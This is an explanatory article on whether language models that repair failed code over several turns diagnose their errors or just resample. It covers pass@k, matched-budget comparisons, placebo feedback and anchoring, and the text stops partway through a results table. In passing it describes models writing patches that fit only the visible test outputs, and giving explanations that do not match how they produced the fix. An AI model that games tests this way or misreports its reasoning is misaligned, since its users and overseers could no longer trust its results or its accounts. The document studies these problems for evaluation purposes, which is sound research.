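# Error diagnosis versus resampling when language models repair code over several turns

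## Why does a successful retry not show that the model found the error?

Programs written by large language models often fail on the first try, and the usual response is to let the model try again. In *self-repair*, the model gets its failed program, usually with feedback about the failure, and an instruction to correct it. In *fresh resampling*, the model gets only the original task. Coding agents, which are language models that can also run commands and edit files, go through some version of self-repair many times in a single job.

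When a model's retry produces a working program, the model may have diagnosed the error. Here, *diagnosis* means identifying where and why the program was wrong, in a way that determines the correction. But models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second attempt differs from the first and may pass by chance. Diagnosis and chance both raise the share of tasks solved, but a patch based on the true cause is more likely than a lucky one to work on inputs that nobody tested.

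### One repair loop, step by step

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list. The model's first program sorts the list and takes the last element but one:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    nums = sorted(nums)
    return nums[-2]
```

The loop runs two tests. On `[4, 1, 3]` the function returns 3, which is right. On `[5, 5, 2]` it returns 5 where the right answer is 2, because the program counts the repeated 5 as two values. The loop then builds a new prompt out of the task, the failed program and the *execution feedback*, meaning whatever came back from running the program: here the failing input, the expected output 2 and the observed output 5. The model answers with a second program:

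```python
def second_largest(nums):
    nums = sorted(set(nums))
    return nums[-2]
```

Turning the list into a set drops the repeats. Both tests pass and the loop records a success.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) describes a simple version of this procedure, which allows up to four repair rounds after the first program and stops as soon as a program passes. Attempt *i* is cᵢ = M(p, cᵢ₋₁, eᵢ₋₁), where the model M receives the problem p, its previous code cᵢ₋₁ and the error eᵢ₋₁ that code produced. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) adds a step before the repair. Because a raw error message contains little information about what to fix, a model first writes a short explanation of why the program failed, and the repair starts from that explanation.

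Nothing in the record of the example shows how the model got from one program to the other. It may have noticed the repeated 5. It may also have written out a common solution to a familiar exercise, and it might have done so just as readily with the failed program out of sight. A third kind of answer would have passed too:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    nums = sorted(nums)
    if nums[-1] == nums[-2]:
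        return nums[-3]
    return nums[-2]
```

This version passes both tests and fails on `[5, 5, 5, 2]`. To catch such patches, researchers separate *public tests*, which the model or the repair loop may see, from *hidden tests*, which are used only for scoring. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* with MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. They put one test in the prompt and held back the other two. In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, Jha (2026) collected 488 failed programs from three open models of 26 to 32 billion parameters. Of these, 212 passed every public test, so a loop that starts only after a public test fails would not have tried to repair them.

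Hidden tests make a lucky pass rarer, but passing them does not show that the fault is gone. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) planted two known faults in each of 50 pieces of robot navigation software and asked current models to repair them. Claude Opus 5.5 passed every hidden check on 49 of the 50 tasks, but only 17 of those 49 repairs removed both faults. Some of these failures are excusable because 18 of the 32 faults left behind were configuration constants whose correct value the documentation did not state. Still, the pass rate alone would have suggested that the model had nearly solved the problem.

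### What repetition alone achieves

If each independent attempt at a task passes with probability *p*, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that solves the task 30% of the time and has no ability to find its own mistakes therefore has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, of passing the test if it can retry up to four times.

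The standard measure of this effect is *pass@k*, the share of tasks for which at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by generating *n* attempts per task (they used 200), counting the *c* that pass, and averaging 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) over the tasks. The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* all fail. Without any feedback, their model Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

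An average pass rate of 0.3 is not the same thing as a chance of 0.3 on every task, though, and the formula misleads when people feed it the average. For three of the HumanEval problems, the same work gives Codex's chance per sample as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula then gives:

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.17 | 0.61 | over 0.99 |
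| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

The three chances average about 0.36. With that average, the formula predicts that five attempts solve 89% of such tasks, but the true figure for these three is 54%. Retries also go only to tasks that have already failed once, which are harder on average.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't true of self-repair because the failed program is in the prompt. Models show *anchoring*, a tendency to reproduce or lightly edit an earlier attempt because it is there. A repair loop can therefore do worse than 0.83 in the example, as well as better. The number is best used as a baseline, with a five-attempt loop credited for diagnosis only to the extent that it does better than five uninformed attempts.

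### The early methods and their baselines

Repair by prompting spread in the spring of 2023 through three methods. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write an output, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had the model write a note after each failure about what had gone wrong, and kept the note in the prompt for the next try. Self-Debugging (Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind) gave the model test results and could also have it explain its own code line by line, as programmers do in rubber duck debugging.

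Most of the headline gains come from comparing a model that retries in a loop with a model that got one attempt. Shinn and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 91.0% on HumanEval with Reflexion, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone with a single sample per problem. Madaan and colleagues likewise compare GPT-4 with and without refinement. On a task of making programs run faster, it succeeded on 36.0% of programs with refinement and 27.3% without.

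Three exceptions deserve some weight. In a side check by Madaan and colleagues, human raters preferred refined outputs to four unrefined samples from ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues found that generating one database query and debugging it matched a baseline with 16 samples, although the baseline had no tests and chose among its samples by majority vote. On 50 hard Rust problems, Shinn and colleagues found that retries with test results but no written reflection solved 60%, the same as a single attempt, while the full method solved 68%. This suggests that repeated attempts alone don't explain the gains, but the difference is only four problems, and the retries without reflection still had the old program in the prompt, so they were not fresh attempts.

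A successful retry doesn't show whether independent samples would have done as well with the same budget, a question Olausson and colleagues ask directly. The answer can reverse a conclusion about self-repair. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that self-repair with a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model scored 12.2 percentage points higher than no retry, but lower than fresh resampling with the same number of attempts.

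### Four signs of diagnosis

Nobody can watch a model understand a bug, so a usable definition has to rest on what an experiment can observe. If a model diagnoses its errors, four things should hold:

1. Self-repair solves more tasks than fresh resampling at equal cost.
2. The gain disappears when the feedback is made uninformative.
3. The edits fall on the fault.
4. The stated cause is true, and the patch depends on it.

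Each of these can hold without diagnosis, and most can fail in spite of it.

A fair comparison needs a *matched budget*, which means the same number of attempts or the same number of generated tokens (the word fragments in which models write). Olausson and colleagues count programs in their main results, so they compare ten first programs with one repair each against twenty fresh programs. Because this count leaves out the explanations, they repeat the comparison in tokens. When both methods run on the same tasks, the informative cases are the *discordant pairs*, the tasks that only one method solves. Jha compares edits confined to suspect lines with fresh attempts and reports that the edits alone solved 3 tasks and the fresh attempts alone solved 40. If the methods were equally good, each of these tasks would be a coin toss, and a split at least this lopsided would occur about three times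 in a billion.

Yet when self-repair beats resampling, the reason may only be that the failed program was a good draft. A program with one wrong line out of twenty can be a better starting point than no program, even for a model that changes lines more or less at random. A loss for self-repair is ambiguous too. Olausson and colleagues found, with 2023 models, that repair tends to succeed on tasks where a new sample succeeds anyway, so the comparison can miss real debugging skill.

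A *placebo* is a control that resembles real feedback but leaves out its content, such as a bare notice that the program is wrong. On MBPP, Chen and colleagues measured GPT-4's accuracy at 72.8% before any debugging, 78.8% after a bare notice and 80.6% after feedback with the test output, so 6.0 of the 7.8 points came without any details of the failure. GPT-4 may still have diagnosed errors in those cases by rereading its own code. A gain that does depend on the details shows that the model used them, but it may have used them only to reproduce the expected answer. For example, if the feedback gives the expected output 2 for `[5, 5, 2]`, the model can write a special case for that one list.

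**Edits on the fault.** *Fault localization* means identifying the file, function or line that contains the fault. It shows where the fault is but doesn't explain why the code fails. The body of `second_largest` has two lines, so a random one-line edit changes the sorting line half the time. A correct fix could also change the return line instead, so that it skips every copy of the largest value. In *From Finding to Fixing*, which used three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) also found in real software that a single reference patch does not capture all the places where successful repairs change the code.

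A model may also know which line is faulty and still rewrite the whole program. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) shows GPT-5.2 replacing an entire binary search program to correct it. The benchmark measures *edit precision*, the share of a model's edited lines that were needed, and *bug recall*, the share of known bugs that its edits fix. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the unit tests on 76.1% of the tasks with an edit precision of 39.7%, even though it was told to change as little as possible. This is good evidence that the model tends to regenerate code, but weaker evidence that it could not find the bug.

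A successful retry doesn't show that the model identified the true cause of the error or that the patch depended on identifying it. Models often explain their repairs, but these explanations are unreliable. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of 80 explanations by GPT-4 to be clearly inaccurate. Madaan and colleagues manually reviewed successful refinements and found partly incorrect feedback in 33% of them, so a repair can succeed despite a wrong explanation. Even a correct explanation may have played no part in the patch, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced the code.

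*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 400 *trajectories*, the full records of an agent's reasoning, actions and tool outputs. Of the runs that solved their task, 96.7% contained at least one false claim about the code or the task, so correcting false claims is more informative than counting them. When the researchers traced a defect in a failed patch to a false claim and replayed the run with that claim corrected, the agent fixed the defect in 89.0% of cases. The study used four open-weight models because commercial models typically do not expose their full reasoning, which also makes this sign hard to check in the strongest closed models.

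A model can also diagnose some errors and guess at others. Suppose it diagnoses the fault in 20% of its retries and always fixes it, and in the other 80% it guesses and passes with probability 0.3. It passes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% of the time, and fewer than half of those passes come from diagnosis. We can't tell from a single pass whether the model diagnosed the fault or guessed, so experiments have to compare rates over many failures. A single retry can also combine the two, as when an error message leads the model to the right function but the model guesses at the correction.

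Strong models produce few failures to study. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder and more recent problems, the three models Jha tested left 122, 46 and 13 failed programs, from weakest to strongest. This is one reason most of the placebo-controlled evidence comes from small and mid-sized open models. Repeated attempts raise the chance of a pass for any model that samples its answers, but diagnosis may account for a quite different share of passes in frontier models.

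## Does repair beat fresh attempts at the same cost?

For the models of 2023, repair sometimes beat fresh attempts at the same cost, but not by much. Small open models still tend to do better with fresh attempts. The frontier models compared in 2026 do better with repair when the loop includes test results, though it is less clear that diagnosis is the reason.

### Counting the programs in a repair tree

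Later work builds on the comparison by Olausson and colleagues, who tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama 13B, an open model from Meta. They treat self-repair as a tree that starts with *n*ₚ initial programs. If none passes, the model writes explanations and repairs for each one. In most of the experiments, each explanation and its repair come from a single call. With *n*fr explanation-repair pairs per initial program, the tree contains *k* = *n*ₚ + *n*ₚ × *n*fr programs. They compare this tree with *k* fresh programs from the same model.

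The same budget can therefore buy trees of very different shapes. Ten drafts with one repair each make 10 + 10 × 1 = 20 programs, and two drafts with ten repairs each make 2 + 2 × 10 = 22. With GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS, a collection of interview and contest problems, the first shape reached 1.05 times the pass rate of fresh attempts and the second only 0.97 times. (These are ratios, so 1.05 would turn a pass rate of 50% into 52.5%.)

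| Model | Benchmark | Self-repair relative to fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | APPS | up to 8% better |
| GPT-3.5 | APPS | marginal gains, only with the most drafts |
| GPT-3.5 | HumanEval | up to 3% better, near the ceiling |
| Code Llama | HumanEval | up to 10% better |
| Code Llama | APPS | mostly level or worse |

The "up to" figures overstate the typical benefit of repair, since each is the best result among many tree shapes. Repair sometimes helped more on harder problems, with GPT-3.5 gaining up to 34% on the contest-level part of APPS. Extra drafts consistently improved repair's results relative to fresh attempts, while extra repairs of the same draft were rarely worth the compute. Olausson and colleagues suggest that with more drafts, one is more likely to be nearly right.

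The trends were much the same when the researchers counted generated tokens instead of programs. Repair looked somewhat worse when the loop worked through one draft at a time, as people do in a chat window.

The researchers suspected that the models were bad at explaining their own errors, so they had better debuggers write the explanations. Code Llama's repairs on HumanEval passed 9.1% of the time with its own explanations, 20.1% with GPT-3.5's and 39.3% with GPT-4's. With this help, the weaker models' repairs beat their own fresh attempts at every budget. This doesn't quite show that repair wins at the same cost, because the baseline used only the weaker model, and anyone with access to GPT-4 could have asked it to write the program.

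Sixteen people, nearly all graduate students, explained the faults in 40 failed programs for GPT-4 to repair. The share of GPT-4's repairs that passed was 33.3% when it used its own explanations and 52.6% when it used theirs. The participants could see the error message and two of GPT-4's explanations, and the comparison did not count their time. Still, GPT-4 could evidently make many corrections that it could not work out for itself.

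### Newer models, and where the token savings come from

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Johin Arimbur gave seven newer models up to five attempts with error messages. The models were four Llama models from Meta, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Every model improved over its single-attempt score, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. For four of the models, Arimbur also drew five independent samples for each of the 164 HumanEval problems.

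| Model | Self-repair | Fresh, 5 samples | Tokens, self-repair | Tokens, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Repair solved four more problems than fresh attempts with Llama 3.3 70B, six more with Scout, the same number with Qwen3, and five fewer with the 8B model. These differences are small, but the 8B result fits Verma's finding that fresh attempts did better than repair at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and matched the best repair method at 7 billion.

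Arimbur also points out that the comparison is confounded, because the two methods differ in randomness as well as in feedback. Repair ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token, and resampling ran at 0.8, where it picks more randomly. A higher temperature makes samples more varied but often makes each one a little less accurate, so it's hard to guess which method this difference favoured.

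The token savings, which range from 11% for the 8B model to 54% for Qwen3, look like the more solid result. Arimbur attributes them to repair generating only a corrected function, but the counts suggest they come from the repair loop stopping once a solution passes. Llama 3.3 70B solved 136 problems on its first attempt, so repair took 236 calls in total, compared with 820 for five samples of every problem. That works out to about 475 tokens per call for repair and 280 for a fresh sample. If the fresh attempts had also stopped once a solution passed, they would have needed a similar number of calls and probably fewer tokens than repair. In Verma's experiments, where fresh attempts could stop early too, they used the fewest tokens at all three model sizes.

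Repair rates varied widely by error type. On HumanEval, models repaired about 77% of name errors (the program uses a name it never defined), 66% of syntax errors and 45% of assertion errors (the program runs but gives a wrong answer). The message for a name error contains most of the diagnosis, while an assertion error leaves the model to work out what went wrong. We would expect this ordering if models read messages well and diagnose less well. But a fresh attempt may also avoid a forgotten definition by luck, and Arimbur gives no breakdown by error type for the fresh samples. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) concentrates on assertion errors because a trace (a record of the values inside a running program) should add the most information there.

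### Most of the gain comes in the first rounds

*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) tests a single round of revision. Seven models each wrote one draft per task on three Python benchmarks, and two methods each revised that draft. Self-Debug, which uses execution feedback, raised the pass rate in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 9.57 points, and left it unchanged in the other five. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own work, lowered the pass rate in 16 combinations, by up to 8.07 points, and raised it in four.

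Self-Refine often broke programs that were already correct, while Self-Debug rarely did, and this accounts for much of the difference. Test results let a loop leave passing programs alone, which helps even if the model understands nothing about the failures. The comparison was also against keeping the original draft, so a second draft written from scratch might have gained as much as Self-Debug did.

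Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, followed repair loops for up to ten rounds. They ran six set-ups, built from four existing tools and a plain chat loop, on three low-cost models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-4o mini. The tasks were writing code, writing tests and translating code between languages. In nearly every set-up, the first three or four repairs produced most of the gain, and almost nothing changed after the fifth to seventh. In the plain chat loop, the number of completed tasks rose by 267% at the first repair, 92% at the second, 12% at the third and not at all at the tenth.

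OpenCodeInterpreter is a tool that writes a program, runs it and revises it. Its first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 4.6% when the first prompt included the tests, and by 871% when it didn't. The larger gain was counted as repair, but it came from the models learning from the test results what the task required, not from better debugging.

Arimbur's results flatten in a similar way, with 76% to 95% of the total gain coming in the first two repair rounds. This flattening is not evidence that models fix the errors they can diagnose and then run out, because independent attempts flatten too. On a task that a model solves half the time, the second attempt adds 25 points to the chance of success, the third 12.5 and the fourth about 6. Easy tasks also tend to be solved first, which leaves harder ones for later rounds. Verma found diminishing returns in every condition, including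 fresh attempts, with about half of the attainable gain achieved by the second round and almost all of it by the seventh. A limit of three or four rounds is still sensible in practice.

### Agents against repeated attempts in programming contests

Besides reading error messages, a coding agent can write its own tests, run experiments and change its plan. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) tested whether this works better than independent attempts on the same budget. They used 216 problems from the contest site Codeforces, all published after the release of the models they tested. The budget for each problem was $2 or, in a second comparison, 50 model calls. They compared three ways of spending it: independent attempts, one run of SWE-agent (an open agent framework with a terminal), and three separate SWE-agent runs with a third of the money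 each.

Independent attempts solved more problems than either agent set-up at every budget and difficulty level. The agents also solved fewer problems per call, so their longer, more expensive prompts don't explain the result. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were strong in 2025 but are well behind the best current models.

GPT-4.1 sorted the agents' failures into types. The most common was an inefficient algorithm (19.3%), followed by repeated small changes that made no progress (7.4%) and ineffective debugging (7.0%). A program that uses too slow a method has no faulty line to correct. It needs a different method, which a fresh attempt may be more likely to supply. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* cites earlier work with a similar conclusion, that models in programming contests struggle more with understanding the problem than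 with repairing the code.

The Princeton researchers also derive a rule for comparing methods of different cost. If one run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a budget *C* buys *C*/*c* independent runs, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^(*C*/*c*). The best method is the one with the highest −ln(1 − *p*)/*c*. Suppose one call solves a problem 30% of the time, and an agent run costs as much as four calls and solves it 60% of the time. The single call scores 0.357 and the agent 0.916/4 = 0.229. Four independent calls would succeed 76% of the time, so the agent would have to succeed more often than that to be worth its price. On one problem they studied closely, the agent's cost grew almost with the square of the number of calls, because each call processes everything before it.

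The rule requires a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. These experiments used the Codeforces judge, which could check every independent attempt, but few programmers have such a judge. Dong and Shigida tested only one agent framework, and they don't extend the conclusion to ordinary software work, where an agent has to navigate many files before it can write anything.

### Mixing repair with new starts

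A loop can divide its budget between repair and fresh attempts. In *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024) choose which program to refine at each call. The loop can exploit by refining the program that passes the most tests, or explore by refining one it has tried less. A blank program is always among the options, and refining it means starting again from scratch. Their method, REx, comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler must choose among slot machines while still learning how often each one pays.

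For a program that passes a share *h* of the tests and has already had *N* failed refinements, REx draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(1 + *Ch*, 1 + *C*(1 − *h*) + *N*)

and refines the program with the highest draw. A Beta distribution expresses an uncertain belief about a probability, here the probability that refining this program solves the task. The constant *C* sets how much the test results count. The mean of the distribution is (1 + *Ch*)/(2 + *C* + *N*), so every failure lowers it. (The paper prints 2*C* in the denominator, which does not match its own distribution.) For the blank program the terms with *C* drop out and leave Beta(1, 1 + *N*).

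Suppose *C* = 20, a value that worked well in the experiments, and the model has written two programs from scratch. Program A passes four of five tests and program B passes two. Neither solves the task, so the blank program has two failures.

| Option | Belief at first | Mean | Belief after 20 failed refinements of A | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine A | Beta(17, 5) | 0.77 | Beta(17, 25) | 0.40 |
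| Refine B | Beta(9, 13) | 0.41 | Beta(9, 13) | 0.41 |
| Start anew | Beta(1, 3) | 0.25 | Beta(1, 3) | 0.25 |

At first REx almost always refines A, and the draw for starting anew beats A's draw less than 2% of the time. After 20 failures, it beats A's draw 22% of the time, and B's average is slightly higher than A's. To keep the example short, the table leaves out the 20 new programs, which REx would add to its options. If one of them also passed four tests, it would start at 0.77, so REx can keep refining a promising line of repairs for a long time.

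With GPT-4, REx needed about half as many calls as the best earlier method on contest-level APPS problems. It needed no fewer calls on introductory problems, and with a large budget it solved only modestly more problems than its rivals. Most of those rivals were also schedules for repair, so the result does not show that repair beats fresh attempts. REx uses only the share of tests passed, not a diagnosis of the error, and would work the same way with a model that edits at random. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) presents CodeTriage, which learns to judge from the content of a proposed edit whether it is worth pursuing.

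### Frontier models in 2026

Two comparisons from 2026 use much stronger models. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models either five independent attempts or five sequential attempts with all earlier answers in the prompt. In the sequential runs, the model received either only a notice that its code had failed the hidden tests or the details of up to two failed tests, including the expected output. The tasks, 45 from MBPP Pro and 40 from HumanEval Pro, require the model to solve a simple problem and then a harder one that builds on it. The table shows the percentage solved, averaged over three runs.

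| Model | MBPP Pro: independent | Bare notice | Test details | HumanEval Pro: independent | Bare notice | Test details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

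Repair with test details beat independent attempts for every model, by 13 to 64 points. Higher spending doesn't explain the gap, because across the four models together, up to four attempts with test details cost about as much as up to five independent ones when both stopped at the first passing attempt.

The size of the jump is a reason for caution, however. Sonnet 4.6 is a strong model and the tasks are short Python exercises, yet it solved only 36% of them in five independent attempts. It solved 98% after seeing some expected outputs, so those outputs probably revealed a good deal about what the tests required, much as in the OpenCodeInterpreter case. The researchers had already removed 15 tasks whose tests call a function not named in the prompt, and they note that other defects may remain. The expected outputs also came from the same tests that decided the score, so no hidden tests could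 catch a patch that fits only the examples shown.

Weaker models made less use of the same feedback. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its previous program unchanged in 48% of its retries and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 6%, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. This anchoring wastes attempts that fresh resampling would have used to try a new program.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made a similar comparison on longer jobs. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent works at a command line, and gave each method five full runs per task. In the sequential method, each run started with a summary of the previous one. When the agent also learned the test outcome, and any passing run counted, sequential runs solved more:

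| Model | Independent runs | Sequential runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 74.1% | 77.6% |

Without tests, the order reversed. When the model picked the best of its independent runs, its choice averaged 72.3%, compared with 69.3% for the last of five sequential runs. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower after four rounds of revising its own work (73.0%) than after a single run (75.3%). So these models could build on a failed attempt when tests showed that it had failed, but they were poor at detecting failure without tests.

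The budget here is counted in runs, not tokens, and the average gain with tests is four or five tasks. Even a "fresh" agent run already includes many rounds of running and correcting code, so the experiment compares two ways of arranging repair more than it compares repair with no repair. Neither comparison covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### What a win for repair proves

If repair beats fresh attempts at the same cost, the model does better working from a failed program and any feedback on it than starting over. That comparison is most of what someone needs to know to choose between repair and resampling.

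But repair can beat fresh attempts even without diagnosis if the draft is good enough, and a toy calculation shows when. Suppose a program consists of *n* independent decisions and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. A fresh attempt succeeds with probability 0.9ⁿ. Now suppose a draft has exactly one wrong decision and the model can't identify it. If the model picks one decision at random and remakes it, the repair succeeds with probability 0.9/*n*.

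| Decisions in the program | Fresh attempt | Random edit to a nearly correct draft | Edit to the known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 9% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 90% |

On the short program, the random editor does much worse than fresh attempts, so a win for repair there suggests that the model has some information about where the fault is or what the answer should look like. On the long program, the random editor beats fresh attempts by more than a factor of three without any diagnosis. Drafts with a single mistake are rare at that length, but a loop that writes many drafts and keeps the best one selects for them. This may partly explain why extra drafts helped in the experiments of Olausson and colleagues. The random editor's success also means that a win for repair is weaker evidence of diagnosis as programs grow longer, and coding agents work mostly on long programs.

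Earlier answers can also help without any debugging. A model that sees its failed programs can avoid writing them again, whereas independent samples may repeat the same mistake. This could explain some of Sonnet 4.6's gain from being told only that its code had failed, although Yen and colleagues attribute the gain to the model working out for itself why the code failed.

The three conditions allow a rough split of the gains between the bare notice and the test details. On MBPP Pro, Sonnet 4.6 gained 34.8 points over independent attempts, and 17.0 of those came with the bare notice. On HumanEval Pro, the notice accounted for 25.9 of the 61.7 points gained. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the notice changed the result by at most 3.3 points, so nearly all of their gains depended on the test details.

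## Does the model use what the error message says?

Small open models gain little from the content of an error message, and much of that gain just offsets the harm of seeing their own failed program. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repair almost as many programs when told only that the program failed as when shown real test output. But they do worse when given false test details, so they probably use the content. The most informative experiments seem to be missing for the reasoning models of late 2026.

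### What a placebo isolates

A repair prompt usually adds the failed program, a statement that it failed, a request to try again and the details of the failure. If a model does better with this prompt, any of these additions could be responsible. A placebo prompt changes only the details of the failure and keeps everything else the same.

The bare notice is the simplest placebo. A placebo of the same shape as the feedback puts a generic bullet point where the test result would go, such as a reminder to cover every case in the task. A swapped message reports a real failure from some other program. The swapped message is the strictest control because it looks like genuine feedback and differs mainly in being about something else. (Other researchers have built placebos for edits, for the diagnoses given to agents and for training.)

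### Verma's four conditions

Verma used the bare notice. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model from Alibaba, and the tasks were the 378 problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Each model wrote one program per task at temperature 0. If it failed, the model got up to eight retries in each of four conditions:

- **Fresh attempt:** the original task and nothing else.
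- **Bare notice:** the failed program and a statement that it is incorrect.
- **Test output:** the failed program with the failing input, the expected value and the observed value.
- **Reflection:** the same test output, with an instruction to explain the failure in prose before rewriting.

The gap between the fresh attempt and the bare notice shows how much seeing its own failed program hurts a model. The gap between the bare notice and the test output shows how much the details help, and reflection shows whether a written diagnosis adds anything. All retries ran at temperature 0.8, so this comparison avoids the difference in randomness that confounded Arimbur's. The table gives the share of tasks solved after eight retries, with the number of generated tokens in brackets.

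| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | 74.9% (63,000) | 77.8% (76,000) | 82.0% (49,000) |
| Bare notice | 68.8% (90,000) | 70.9% (89,000) | 80.2% (59,000) |
| Test output | 68.8% (129,000) | 73.5% (84,000) | 81.0% (55,000) |
| Reflection | 68.8% (345,000) | 74.3% (284,000) | 82.8% (122,000) |

Seeing the failed program lowered the 1.5B model's score by 6.1 points and the 3B model's by 6.9. The 7B model's scores were too close to tell the conditions apart. Adding test details to the bare notice of failure raised scores by 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points at 1.5B, 3B and 7B, and none of these differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. Reflection used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as fresh attempts and never clearly beat them. The failing inputs in the feedback came from the same tests that decided the score, so any leak would have favored the feedback with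 test details, which makes its lack of a clear benefit more convincing.

### How researchers measure anchoring

Verma's explanation is anchoring. To measure it, he scored how similar the text of each attempt was to the one before it, with 1 meaning identical. Average similarity was 0.30 to 0.38 higher when the model could see its failed program than when it started fresh, and the share of near-identical retries (above 0.95) rose from 2–14% to 33–68%.

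A correct repair can be very similar to the failed program. The fix for `second_largest` only wraps the list in `set()`, and it scores about 0.97 by the usual formula (twice the matching characters divided by the combined length of the two programs). A model that diagnosed errors perfectly would therefore look "anchored" on this measure. High similarity counts against these models only because it came with a lower pass rate. Reflection produced the least similar retries of the three conditions that showed the failed program, and it solved the most tasks or tied for the most.

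The harm might instead come from long prompts, which can distract a small model. Verma tested this by adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt and found no detectable effect on the pass rate. But the examples were correct programs, so they could have helped the model enough to hide any distraction.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measures the same tendency in small agents that call software tools. Once a failed call and its error message were in the prompt, all six models became more likely to write exactly that call again. When they always chose the most likely next token, they wrote that call word for word in 19% of cases, up from 0% before the failure. Most of the effect remained when a neutral message replaced the error, so most of it came from having the call's text in the prompt.

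Verma's penalty also appeared in a 1.5B model at full numerical precision (the main runs used compressed models) and in two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, from another company. Across the six configurations, the penalty was smaller when the model's first attempts were better, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma interprets this as a sign that anchoring does little harm once the first attempt is good.

The correlation is based on only six data points, and two of them are the same model at different precision. Part of the correlation is also arithmetic, because a bad retry can lose points only on tasks that failed at first, and a weak model has more of those. The last column below corrects for this by dividing each loss by the share of tasks that failed at first.

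| Model | Solved at first | Points lost with bare notice | Lost per 100 first failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17 |
| Qwen 1.5B, full precision | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18 |
| Qwen 1.5B, compressed | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 7 |

With this correction the correlation falls to 0.59. The penalty is about the same for models that initially solve 20% of tasks as for those that solve 60%, and only the two largest models do clearly better. That fits the idea that anchoring starts to do little harm at around 7 billion parameters, but it is a weak basis for predicting how frontier models behave.

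### A placebo of the same shape

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used a stricter placebo and harder tasks. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. For each model, İşcan kept only the tasks on which none of its eight earlier samples had passed the public tests. This left 290 task-model pairs covering 202 tasks. Each condition got four new attempts per pair, and an attempt succeeded only if it passed both the public and the hidden tests.

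The feedback listed up to six failed tests with their inputs and expected outputs. The placebo replaced these with the same number of generic bullet points and left the failed program and the rest of the prompt unchanged. İşcan later added a sixth condition containing only the sentence that told the model its solution had failed and to write a corrected, different one.

| Added to the task | Pairs solved, of 290 |
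|---|---|
| Failed program and retry request | 8 |
| Failed program, retry request and generic bullets | 11 |
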